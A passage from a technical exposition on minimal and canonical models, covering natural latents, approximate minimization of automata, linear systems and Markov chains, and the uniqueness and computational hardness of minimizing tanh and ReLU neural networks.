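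Suppose both agents assign the same probabilities to two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each uses a hidden, or *latent*, variable to explain the connection between them. A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies *mediation* if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, and *redundancy* if each observation alone determines $\Lambda$. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. For example, in a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent for two chunks that are far apart. Either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one chunk carries almost no information about the motion in the other.

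The main theorem is that any latent $\Lambda$ with mediation determines any latent $\Lambda'$ with redundancy. In the exact case, redundancy means that $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Given $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore allows only one value of $\Lambda'$.

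If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two are isomorphic. If only the first agent's latent is natural, it is still a function of the second agent's latent, provided that the second latent satisfies mediation. The natural latent is thus the smallest mediator, in that it is a function of every other mediator. This holds for no other kind of latent. The second agent might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent, since both trivially satisfy mediation, so a latent that is a function of every mediator must be a function of $X_1$ and of $X_2$, which is the redundancy condition.

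Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. In the earlier example, a machine announced a side of a square and then one of that side's two corners. One agent could use the side as its latent and another the corner. Both latents satisfy mediation and have four values, the smallest possible number, but neither determines the other. An exact natural latent exists only if either observation reveals some shared feature with certainty and the two observations are independent once that feature is known. For example, if a dealer chooses red or blue at random and then draws one card from each of two decks with backs of that colour, the colour is the natural latent.

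Small errors weaken the theorem only gradually. If mediation holds up to an error of $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, and at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ remain given either observation, then at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits remain given $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation is exact. Let $\Lambda'$ be the majority result of the first batch. Given the second batch, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ remain on average, nearly all from coins that are almost fair. By the theorem, at most about 0.12 bits remain given the bias.

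Wentworth and Lorell offer the bias of a die as an example of an approximate natural latent, but the bias itself is a less clear case. No finite number of flips determines the bias exactly, because it can be an arbitrary real number. One can relax redundancy to require only that each batch add little to what the other reveals about the latent. But a second batch of equal size sharpens the estimate of the bias by about half a bit, however large the batches are. The approximation improves only relative to the information that the batches share, which grows with batch size.

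Latents that satisfy this relaxed condition are called *stochastic*, because the observations need not determine them. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that some function of the observations always does nearly as well, with errors at most nine times as large, but one step of the proof was invalid. Lorell (2026), in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, gives a new proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean. For any two observations with finitely many values, some function of them has a total mediation and redundancy error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Commenters on the post have since lowered this factor to 96 and shown that it cannot be less than about 1.95.

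The theorem bounds only the total error. A stronger version, in which the function must do at least as well as the latent on mediation alone, is false. For a counterexample, let $X_1$ be a fair bit, $X_2$ a noisy copy of it, and the latent a variable that reveals $X_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and is otherwise blank. A constant function has no redundancy error but does slightly worse than the latent on mediation. Any other function of the two bits has a redundancy error at least $1/\lambda$ times that of the latent, and this ratio grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks.

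## What small errors do to uniqueness and computability

The uniqueness theorems for automata and linear systems apply only to models that reproduce a behaviour exactly. But measurements contain errors, and an engineer may accept a slightly wrong model if it is much smaller. The Myhill–Nerode construction no longer works when "equal" is replaced by "equal within a tolerance", because the new relation is not transitive.

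Suppose a machine picks one of three coins at random, announces its choice, and then tosses that coin forever. The coins show heads with probabilities 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and an engineer may merge two coins whose probabilities differ by at most 0.05. The 0.55 coin can merge with either of the others, but those two cannot merge with each other, so there are two different reductions to two coins. If a merged coin takes the average probability, the largest error is 0.025 in both, and no machine with two coins does better, so there is no reason based on behaviour to prefer either reduction. The number of coins needed also depends on what the tolerance applies to. If each original coin only has to be within 0.05 of its replacement, a single 0.55 coin can replace all three.

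The size of the error also depends on the number of observations. The 0.50 coin and the 0.55 coin are hard to tell apart after one toss, but in 10,000 tosses they show about 5,000 and 5,500 heads, with typical deviations of about 50. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For these two coins it is 0.05 for one toss and approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows.

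### Singular values in place of rank

Linear systems have a similar problem with noise. If each output after a pulse is half the one before, the response is 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the Hankel matrix has rank 1. Suppose an engineer measures the second output as 0.51 instead of 0.5. The top left corner of the matrix changes as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.25\end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.51\\ 0.51 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

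The matrix's determinant changes from 0 to −0.0101, so its rank rises from 1 to 2. A low rank requires certain determinants to be exactly zero, and random errors almost never leave them at zero. A noisy 100 × 100 Hankel matrix therefore nearly always has rank 100, and an exact minimal realization of it would mostly describe the noise.

An error in a matrix changes each of its *singular values*, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots$, by at most the size of the error, where the size of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank, and $\sigma_{r+1}$ is the distance from the matrix to the nearest matrix of rank $r$. In the example, the error has size 0.01 and changes the singular values from 1.25 and 0 to about 1.258 and 0.008. The second value is below 0.01, so the engineer can see that it may be pure noise.

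For an infinite Hankel matrix, these numbers are finite only if the response dies away, which excludes the Fibonacci system. If every eigenvalue of $A$ has absolute value below 1, one can calculate them from two matrices called *Gramians*:

$$P=\sum_{k\ge 0} A^kBB^{\top}(A^{\top})^k, \qquad Q=\sum_{k\ge 0}(A^{\top})^kC^{\top}CA^k.$$

$P$ measures how strongly past inputs can excite each direction of the state space, and $Q$ measures how strongly each direction affects future outputs. A change of coordinates alters both matrices but not the eigenvalues of $PQ$, whose square roots are the *Hankel singular values*.

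Every minimal system of this kind has *balanced* coordinates, in which $P$ and $Q$ are the same diagonal matrix, whose entries are the singular values. The response alone does not determine the axes of the state space, but we also measure inputs and outputs by their *energy*, the sum of their squares. If the singular values are all different, this fixes the axes, except that each can point either way.

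### The best smaller system

Lacroce, Balle and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata*, give an example that amounts to the linear system

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its response is ¾, 0, 3/16, 0, 3/64 and so on. The coordinates are already balanced, and the singular values are ⅘ and ⅕.

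*Balanced truncation*, which the control theorist Bruce Moore proposed in 1981, deletes the state variables with the smallest singular values. Deleting the second variable here leaves a one-dimensional system with the response ¾, 0, 0 and so on. If truncation keeps $r$ of $n$ dimensions, then for every input the output error is at most

$$2(\sigma_{r+1}+\cdots+\sigma_n)$$

times as large as the input, where the size of a signal is the square root of its energy. In the example this factor is 0.4. The true maximum is 0.25, which long constant inputs approach.

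Vadym Adamyan, Damir Arov and Mark Krein solved a related problem in 1971, with error measured by the *Hankel norm*. This norm compares only the outputs after the input has stopped. It is the size of the difference between the two systems' Hankel matrices, so no system with $r$ dimensions can have an error below $\sigma_{r+1}$.

The nearest matrix of rank $r$ usually isn't a Hankel matrix. In the example, the nearest matrix of rank 1 has a 3/16 in one of the places for output $h_2$ and a 0 in another, so it does not describe any system. Adamyan, Arov and Krein proved that some Hankel matrix of rank at most $r$ nevertheless achieves the error $\sigma_{r+1}$, and that it is unique. Applied to the example, the formulas of Lacroce and colleagues give a system whose response is ⅘, 0, 0 and so on:

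| One-dimensional system | Response | Hankel-norm error | Sum of squared errors in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced truncation | 0.75, 0, 0, … | 0.220 | 0.0375 |
| Best in the Hankel norm | 0.80, 0, 0, … | 0.200 | 0.0400 |

In this case the truncated system is also the only one-dimensional system with the smallest sum of squares. So the best approximation is unique under each measure but differs between measures.

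If error is measured by the sum of squares, the best approximation may not be unique, even for a system with one input and one output. For example, the response 1, 0, 1 followed by zeros has two best one-dimensional approximations, which begin 0.89, 0.51, 0.30 and 0.89, −0.51, 0.30. In the Hankel norm, its only best one-dimensional approximation is 1 followed by zeros.

The best approximation in the Hankel norm may not be unique when a system has several inputs and outputs. Suppose a system has two separate channels, and a pulse produces a single output of size 1 on the first and ½ on the second. A one-dimensional model that drops the second channel has an error of at least ½, so its output on the first can be anything from ½ to 1½ without increasing the largest error. Keith Glover described all the optimal approximations of such systems in 1984.

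### Approximating weighted automata

A weighted automaton with one letter is a linear system in different notation, so these results apply to it directly. Lacroce and colleagues compute the best approximation in the Hankel norm in polynomial time if the eigenvalues of the transition matrix are below 1 in absolute value. With more letters, *ab* and *ba* are different strings, so the Hankel matrix loses a symmetry the theorem depends on. A version of the theorem for this case still guarantees that a best approximation exists, but *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* points out that the proof does not construct one.

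Truncation works for any number of letters. Balle, Panangaden and Precup (2017), in *Singular Value Automata and Approximate Minimization*, study the balanced form of a weighted automaton, the *singular value automaton*. It exists exactly when the squares of the automaton's values on all strings have a finite sum. If the singular values are all different, its transition weights are unique up to sign. In this form, a transition between states $i$ and $j$ has a weight of at most

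$$\sqrt{\frac{\min(\sigma_i,\sigma_j)}{\max(\sigma_i,\sigma_j)}},$$

so states with very different singular values are only weakly connected. In the example above, the limit is ½, which is exactly the weight between the two states.

Let $f$ be the original function and $\hat f$ the function of the automaton that keeps the first $r$ states. Balle and colleagues prove that

$$\sum_x \big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2 \le \sigma_{r+1}^2+\cdots+\sigma_n^2.$$

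In the example, the error is 0.0375 and the bound is 0.04. The choice of coordinates is essential. Truncating a singular value automaton never increases the sum of the squared values, but deleting a state from another two-state automaton, one not in balanced form, increases it from ⅓ to 4/3.

Truncation may not give the smallest possible sum of squared errors. Finding the minimum is a non-convex problem, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Balle and colleagues see little hope of solving this problem exactly and efficiently.

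Approximation can also stop the weights from forming a probability distribution. In the example by Lacroce and colleagues, the values ¾, 0, 3/16 and so on are the probabilities of strings of different lengths, and they add up to 1. The values in the two approximations add up to only 0.75 and 0.8.

### Automata with finitely many errors

An ordinary automaton either accepts a string or rejects it, so a small error has to mean a small number of misclassified strings. *Hyper-minimization* looks for the smallest automaton that misclassifies only finitely many strings. For a combination lock, one state is enough, because an automaton that rejects everything makes just one error.

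Two states are *almost equivalent* if they disagree on only finitely many continuations. This relation is transitive, because the union of two finite sets of errors is finite. Each letter also takes almost-equivalent states to almost-equivalent states, as *Hyper-Minimization for Deterministic Weighted Tree Automata* (2014) notes for a more general kind of machine. But almost-equivalent states can have different outputs, so the quotient is not well defined. For example, the smallest automaton for the strings that end in *a* has an accepting and a rejecting state, which differ only on the empty continuation. Merging them would cause infinitely many errors, because infinitely many strings lead to each. A state can safely be merged into an almost-equivalent one if only finitely many strings lead to the first state.

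The result of hyper-minimization may not be unique. An automaton for the strings that begin with *a* needs a start state, one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything. No two of these states are almost equivalent, so hyper-minimization cannot remove any of them. But only the empty string ends in the start state, so making that state accepting introduces only one error. The two automata have the same size and are not isomorphic.

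Hyper-minimization takes $O(n \log n)$ time, like Hopcroft's algorithm. *Optimal Hyper-Minimization* (Maletti and Quernheim, 2011) gives a quadratic-time algorithm that finds, among the smallest automata, one with the fewest errors. *On minimising automata with errors* (2011) proves that the problem becomes NP-complete with separate limits on the number of states and the number of errors. The proof turns the vertices of a graph into almost-equivalent states, so that merging two states whose vertices share an edge causes extra errors. The automaton can be reduced within both limits exactly when the graph is 3-colourable.

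A looser standard allows infinitely many errors in total but only finitely many among the prefixes of any one infinite string. An automaton that rejects everything meets this standard for the language of any number of *a*'s followed by one *b*. *Minimisation of Deterministic Parity and Buchi Automata* (2010) shows that finding a smallest automaton that meets this standard is also easy.

### Distances between Markov chains

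For Markov chains, a *bisimulation metric* replaces the yes-or-no question of whether two states are bisimilar with a distance. Josée Desharnais and colleagues developed metrics of this kind. In a simple version, two states have distance 1 if their outputs differ. Otherwise

$$d(s,t)=W_d(P_s,P_t),$$

where $P_s$ and $P_t$ are the distributions of their next states. $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance between them, with the change from one state to another measured by $d$. The equation defines $d$ in terms of itself, so one takes its smallest solution. Two states then have distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

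The bisimulation metric measures structure as well as behaviour, so a small distance guarantees similar behaviour, but states that behave identically can still be far apart. In Rosario Freytes's seven-state chain, *a* and *b* behave identically, but *a* leads to *c* and *b* leads to *d* or *e*. States *A* and *B* have different outputs, so their distance is 1. From *c* the chain moves to *A* or *B* with equal probability, and from *d* it always moves to *A*, so the distance between *c* and *d* is ½. The distance between *c* and *e* is also ½, and therefore so is the distance between *a* and *b*.

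With such a metric, one can look for the best approximation of a chain by one with only $k$ states. Giovanni Bacci and colleagues proved in 2017 that a best approximation always exists. Deciding whether some $k$-state chain lies within a given distance of the original is NP-hard and in PSPACE, while merging exactly bisimilar states takes polynomial time. Approximation is harder because the $k$ new states need not correspond to groups of old ones, and finding their transition probabilities is a non-convex problem.

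A machine with one state too few can be much less likely to generate a given sequence. Vieira and Budroni (2021), in *Temporal correlations in the simplest measurement sequences*, looked for machines that generate a given sequence of 0s and 1s with the highest possible probability. A five-state machine can generate 001011 with certainty, but the best four-state machine they found generates it with probability 8/27, or about 0.30. They searched numerically through all sequences of up to ten symbols and conjecture that a machine with too few states to generate a sequence with certainty never generates it with probability above $1/e$, about 0.37. The best machines for different sequences had very different structures.

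### When similar behaviour implies similar structure

In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (August 2026), Cifuentes studies whether two systems that behave almost identically have models with almost the same structure. The question was prompted by the observation that separately trained neural networks sometimes develop similar internal representations, though networks with similar outputs can also have dissimilar ones. The paper extends the exact theorems of Rosas and colleagues to models with small errors.

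An *ε-reduction* maps the states of one transducer onto those of another. It must preserve the starting distribution and, for every state and action, the joint distribution of the output and the next state, each to within a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon=0$, the map merges states exactly. Applying one ε-reduction after another gives a reduction whose error is at most the sum of their errors.

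To compare behaviours, let $D_n$ be the largest total variation distance between the two systems' first $n$ outputs under any sequence of $n$ actions. An ε-reduction adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ at the start and at every step, so $D_n\le(n+1)\varepsilon$. For a discount factor $\gamma<1$, which gives less weight to later outputs, Cifuentes concludes that

$$\sum_{n\ge 0}\gamma^nD_n\le\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

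With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is $100\varepsilon$. The sum cannot exceed 9, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.09. No such bound exists without discounting. For example, the 0.50 and 0.55 coins have a 0.05-reduction between them, but $D_n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

The converse fails for transducers in general, even when two transducers behave identically. In Cifuentes's counterexample, a system emits the symbol \$ and then either 0 forever or 1 forever, with equal probability, whatever the actions. A three-state machine does this by tossing a coin at the start. A seven-state machine tosses two coins at the start, and the next action determines which one it uses. If the coins came up 0 and 1, the machine is in a state that emits 0 after one action and 1 after the other. No state of the three-state machine responds to actions in this way.

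As a result, the two machines cannot both be $\delta$-reduced, with $\delta<1$, to the same transducer with exactly this behaviour. If the common target may have any behaviour, $\delta$ must still be at least ½. So approximate reduction, like exact reduction, does not give a canonical model. The seven-state machine isn't predictive, because its state contains two coin tosses that an observer cannot yet know.

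Minimal linear models are more stable. Let $d$ be the rank of the original behaviour's Hankel matrix, and let $K$ be an invertible block of that matrix formed by $d$ histories and $d$ tests, including the empty test. If a second behaviour is close to the original, a state of its linear model makes nearly the right predictions for these tests. Cifuentes maps this state to the state of the original model that makes exactly the same predictions for them. If $D_n\le\varepsilon$ for every $n$, and $\varepsilon$ is less than the smallest singular value of $K$ divided by $d$, the map is a linear reduction with error at most $2\Gamma\varepsilon$. The constant $\Gamma$ is the largest value of $\|vK^{-1}\|_1$ over row vectors $v$ with entries between −1 and 1.

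For the two-state source, started in state A, we can use the empty history and the history 1, together with the empty test and the test 0. Then

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix},\qquad K^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-4&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Gamma=9.$$

The theorem therefore gives an error of at most $18\varepsilon$ for all $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.087. The limit on $\varepsilon$ ensures that the second behaviour's rank is no lower than the original's, since otherwise its states could not cover the original state space. Its rank can be much higher, as is usual for noisy behaviours, because the map discards the extra dimensions.

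The requirement that $D_n$ stay small for every $n$ is strict. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.501 fails it when compared with a fair coin, because enough tosses will distinguish the two. But Cifuentes's proof uses only the weaker condition that no single output sequence changes its probability by more than $\varepsilon$. For these coins the largest change is about 0.001, so the proof also covers small permanent changes.

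Other limits remain. The bound applies to minimal linear models, and for larger ones the error has no common limit. It also depends on a particular way of measuring vectors, by the smallest total weight needed to build them from rows of the Hankel matrix. In the other direction, a linear reduction with error $\varepsilon$ guarantees only that

$$D_n\le\frac{n+2}{2}\,m^n\varepsilon,$$

where $m$ is the number of possible outputs. With two outputs and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this says nothing about sequences of eight or more symbols.

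A small change in a process can abruptly change its smallest predictive model. One example is a process that behaves like a fair coin unless its first $n$ outputs are all 0, in which case it emits 0 forever. $D_n$ between this process and a fair coin never exceeds $2^{-n}$, whatever the number of outputs, which is about one in a million for $n=20$. The fair coin's ε-transducer has one state, but for $n=20$ the other process's has 22, including one that always emits 0. Any reduction to the fair coin has an error of at least ½ in that state, however rarely the process reaches it. The linear model avoids this problem because the rows of its Hankel matrix contain the probabilities of whole sequences, so the row for an unlikely history has only small entries.

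Cifuentes restores stability by requiring the two behaviours to allow exactly the same histories and to be close after every one of them, including very unlikely ones. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the futures of two different predictive states of the original behaviour. If the second behaviour is within $\varepsilon$ of the original after every history, and $\varepsilon < \min(1, \Delta/2)$, then every predictive transducer for the second behaviour has an ε-reduction to the original ε-transducer.

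The gap $\Delta$ makes up for the missing transitivity. If two histories have the same future in the second behaviour, their futures in the original differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. This is less than $\Delta$, so the histories must belong to the same predictive state. One example is a three-state chain in which each state emits its own number, and the chain then stays put with probability ½ or moves to each of the other states with probability ¼. If the chain starts in a random state, $\Delta$ is 1/6, so the theorem allows changes of less than 1/12 in the starting probabilities.

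As stated, the theorem again excludes the 0.501 coin, because it compares futures of unlimited length. The same proof works with discounted distances, but the error gains a factor of $1/\gamma$. The proof still requires a positive gap, which every finite ε-transducer has but an infinite one may lack. The two-state source has no positive gap, because its predictive states get arbitrarily close together as the run of 1s grows. The stability theorem for predictive models therefore does not apply to this source, although its two-dimensional linear model is stable.

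## Feedforward networks and the uniqueness of their weights

A feedforward network passes each input through a series of layers and stores nothing between inputs. Unlike a recurrent network, it has no states to merge, and its behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs. Minimizing it means reducing the number of *hidden units*, the nodes between the input and the output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of values from the layer before, adds a constant called its *bias*, and applies a fixed *activation function* to the result. Whether a function has only one smallest network depends largely on the activation function.

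### One hidden layer of tanh units

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and satisfies $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh z$. A network with one input and $h$ hidden units of this kind computes

$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the incoming weight of unit $i$, $c_i$ its bias and $a_i$ its outgoing weight. Some networks are larger than necessary, for example

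$$2\tanh(x+1) + 3\tanh(x+1) - \tanh(-x-1) = 6\tanh(x+1).$$

The first two units on the left are identical, so their outgoing weights add up to 5. The third is their mirror image and contributes 1 more.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a network of this kind is minimal unless some unit's incoming weights are all zero, some unit's outgoing weight is zero, or two units have the same incoming weights and bias up to a common change of sign (as restated in *Searching for Minimal Optimal Neural Networks*, Ho and Dinh, 2021). He also proved that two minimal networks that compute the same function differ only in the order of their units and in sign changes that turn $(a_i, b_i, c_i)$ into $(-a_i, -b_i, -c_i)$. A minimal network with $n$ hidden units therefore has exactly $2^n\, n!$ versions, or about 3.7 billion for ten units.

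That is still very few compared with linear systems. If hidden units passed on their weighted sums unchanged, the smallest number of units would be the rank of the matrix that maps inputs to outputs, and every invertible change of coordinates would give another smallest network. The nonlinearity of tanh rules out almost all of these changes.

For networks with one input, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) explain why in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*. Extended to complex numbers, tanh has *poles*, points where its value becomes infinite, at $\pm i\pi/2$, $\pm 3i\pi/2$ and so on. The poles of $\tanh(bx+c)$ therefore lie on the vertical line through $-c/b$, with the nearest ones $\pi/(2|b|)$ from the real axis. If several units of a minimal network have their poles on the same line, their values of $|b|$ all differ, because otherwise two of the units would be the same up to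 sign. The unit with the largest $|b|$ has the poles closest to the real axis on that line, and no other unit cancels them. Hence a minimal network with at least one hidden unit never computes a constant.

One can prove uniqueness by subtracting one minimal network from another that computes the same function. The combined network computes zero, so all its poles must cancel. They can cancel only if each unit of the first network has the same weights as a unit of the second, up to sign.

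The poles also show that every tanh network with one hidden layer that computes $f$, however large, contains all the units of the smallest one up to sign, though it may split a unit's outgoing weight among several copies. Anyone who knew $f$ exactly would therefore know which units to look for. For tanh networks, knowing $f$ on any interval is enough, because its values there determine it everywhere, but many different functions fit a finite set of training examples.

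*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives an algorithm for finding the smallest network. It first removes units with zero incoming weight and adds their constant contributions to $d$. It then flips signs to make all incoming weights positive, sorts the units by incoming weight and bias, and merges those for which both are equal. Finally, it removes merged units whose outgoing weights have cancelled out. Sorting is the slowest step, so the algorithm takes $O(h \log h)$ time.

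Ho and Dinh try to recover the smallest network from noisy data. They fit a network with too many hidden units, with a penalty proportional to the length of each unit's weight vector. They then fit it again, with the heaviest penalties on the units whose weight vectors were shortest in the first fit. If a minimal network plus Gaussian noise generated the data, and the penalties shrink at suitable rates, the probability that the second fit has the right number of nonzero units approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. Ho and Dinh assume that each fit finds the best possible weights, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

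### Deeper tanh networks

In 1994, Charles Fefferman extended uniqueness to tanh networks with several layers. The function determines the number of layers, the number of units in each and all the weights, again up to reordering and sign changes. Fefferman needed several conditions, which Vlačić and Bölcskei list. Every unit must connect to every unit of the next layer. The biases within a layer must be nonzero and all different. If a unit sends weights to two units of the next layer, the ratio of these weights must not equal a fraction of integers with a denominator of $100D^2$ or less, where $D$ is the number of units in that next layer. Weights and biases drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet the last two conditions with probability 1.

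Fefferman's proof again uses the points where the function becomes infinite or otherwise stops being analytic. Near a pole of a first-layer unit, the input to the second layer takes all sufficiently large complex values, including infinitely many at which tanh has a pole. The poles of the second layer therefore accumulate at those of the first, which distinguishes the layers.

Vlačić and Bölcskei removed Fefferman's conditions. Their theorem allows connections to be missing or to skip layers. It requires only that every hidden unit leads to the output, and that no two units that receive the same values have the same incoming weights and bias up to sign. Merging and removing units puts any tanh network in this form, and two networks in this form that compute the same function differ only in the order of their units and in signs. So if sign changes count as changes of coordinates, every function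 that a tanh network computes has a canonical minimal model among tanh networks.

They also give a general test for other activation functions. The test applies to networks that have been simplified as far as the identities for a single layer allow. Uniqueness up to those identities holds exactly when the empty network is the only one of these that computes zero everywhere. Similarly, a linear map is one-to-one exactly when it sends only zero to zero. Tanh passes the test, but the most common activation function in modern networks does not.

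### ReLU networks

The *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, outputs $\max(0,z)$. It fails the test because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ is zero for every $x$, although no single-layer identity simplifies this expression.

ReLU also allows *rescaling*. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes nothing, so every ReLU network belongs to a continuous family with the same function. One can treat this as a harmless change of coordinates, like the sign changes of tanh units. But even then the smallest network may not be unique, because

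$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-c) - c = x \qquad\text{for every } c.$$

Both units bend at $x=-c$, and the bends cancel. A single hidden unit cannot compute $x$ because its output is constant on half the line, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least two units. Reordering and rescaling the units never move a bend, so they cannot convert between the smallest networks given by different values of $c$.

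Unlike $x$, the function $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ cannot be computed without a hidden layer. If all signals must pass through a single hidden layer, this function needs three hidden units, two of which only pass on $x_2$, and $c$ is again free. If the network may also connect inputs directly to the output, one hidden unit is enough, but there are two such networks up to rescaling, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$. As with nondeterministic automata, uniqueness depends on which machines are allowed.

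*Local Observability and Moving Horizon Estimation-based Training of Feedforward Neural Networks* (2026) treats the weights of a network as the state of a system and studies whether they are observable. It considers three ReLU units without biases whose outgoing weights are all 1. If their incoming weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ have the same sign, no sequence of inputs reveals more than the sum $a+b+c$. The network is larger than necessary, and merging the three units into one removes the ambiguity. For the function $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, however, the weights remain ambiguous even in the smallest networks.

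For many ReLU networks, however, the only networks of the same shape that compute the same function are those obtained by reordering and rescaling units. This is because the weights can be worked out from where the function bends. With two inputs, a first-layer unit bends the function along a straight line, whose position determines the unit's incoming weights and bias up to scale. A second-layer unit bends the function along a path that can change direction where it crosses those lines. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert used this geometry in 2020 to show that every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output has at least one network that is unique in this sense. In the same year, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed how to find the bends by querying a network, which often makes it possible to recover its weights from its outputs alone.

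In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call any further redundancy a *hidden symmetry*. One kind arises when several second-layer units are on for every input. These units then act linearly, so small invertible changes of coordinates can mix them, as with the states of a linear system. Grigsby and colleagues proved that networks without hidden symmetries exist whenever no layer is narrower than the input. Their experiments with random weights suggest that such networks become rarer as depth increases and more common as the layers and the input get wider.

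Checking a network piece by piece can miss hidden symmetries. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks in which the function of every two consecutive layers determines their weights, but the function of the whole network does not. It also gives a complete list of symmetries for generic three-layer bottleneck networks. Myrisiotis (2026) reports in *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* that Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar found a polynomial-time test for such networks when the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. The test decides whether two generic choices of weights give the same function.

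### How hard it is to find a smallest network

Even testing whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is hard in general. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows that the problem is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. Here, the proof can be a list of which units are on for some input where the networks differ. Both networks are linear within that pattern, so linear programming can confirm that such an input exists.

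It is equally hard to decide whether deleting a particular set of hidden units would change the function. Given two networks $N$ and $M$, we can build a larger one whose last hidden unit computes $N(x)-M(x)$ and passes it to the output. Deleting that unit makes the output zero, so the function stays the same exactly when $N$ and $M$ are equivalent.

A network with no removable units need not be minimal. The two-unit network for $x$ no longer computes $x$ if one deletes either unit or both, but a direct connection from input to output could replace them. Testing units one at a time can also miss units that are removable together. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, deleting either unit alone changes the function, but deleting both does not.

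Wurm places two further questions in $\Pi_2^P$, a class that contains both NP and coNP. One is whether a network is minimal, meaning that every smaller network gives a different output on some input. The other is whether a network has no removable set of hidden units. Wurm leaves open whether either question is among the hardest in that class.

Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proves that approximate minimization is hard even with a single input. The proof turns a logical formula with $n$ variables into a ReLU network whose input is a number between 0 and 1. The number's first $n$ binary digits represent the variables' truth values. If some choice of truth values satisfies the formula, the network outputs 1 on a short interval around the corresponding number. Otherwise, it outputs 0 everywhere. The zero function needs no hidden units,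 whereas a function that is nonzero only on a bounded interval needs some, so exact minimization is also NP-hard.

For the approximate version, Lee adds a small bump so that the target is never exactly zero. With $d$ inputs, the smallest adequate network has no hidden units if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least $d+2$ if it is satisfiable. The target's maximum value is 1, but the tolerance is only $2^{-n-d-3}$, or about 0.00000006 with twenty variables and one input. Lee's theorem thus does not rule out fast methods that accept larger errors.

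A tanh network with random weights almost never meets Sussmann's conditions for a reducible network exactly, but a small change to the weights may make it do so. Farrugia-Roberts asks how few hidden units are enough if one may first change each weight and bias by at most $\varepsilon$. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.05$, three units with incoming weight 1, outgoing weight 1 and biases 0, 0.1 and 0.2 can be reduced to two. One can merge the first two units by moving their biases to 0.05, or the last two by moving theirs to 0.15, but one can't merge all three.

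Finding the smallest number of units is NP-complete. Each unit corresponds to a point in the plane, with its incoming weight and bias as coordinates, and several units can merge when a square of side $2\varepsilon$ contains all their points. The problem therefore includes covering a set of points with as few such squares as possible. Farrugia-Roberts gives a quadratic-time method for finding an upper bound, which compares each unit with the first member of each existing group. In the example it merges nothing and returns three. The worst cases are artificial, and practical ones may be easier. However, a network can be approximately compressible even if its weights are not close to those of a smaller network, since very different weights can give similar functions.

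Myrisiotis studies networks whose weights must come from a given list of numbers, with each entry used at most once. Rescaling a unit can then affect whether a network can be built, even though it leaves the function unchanged, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ uses the weights 1 and 1 while $\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ uses 2 and ½. Deciding whether such a network can match even two examples is NP-complete. Deciding whether one with at most three units, including the output, can match a given ReLU network on all real inputs is NP-hard and coNP-hard. When the limit on the number of units is part of the problem, Myrisiotis shows that the problem lies in $\Sigma_2^P$, the class of complements of problems in $\Pi_2^P$, but leaves its exact complexity open.

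### Merging neurons by bisimulation

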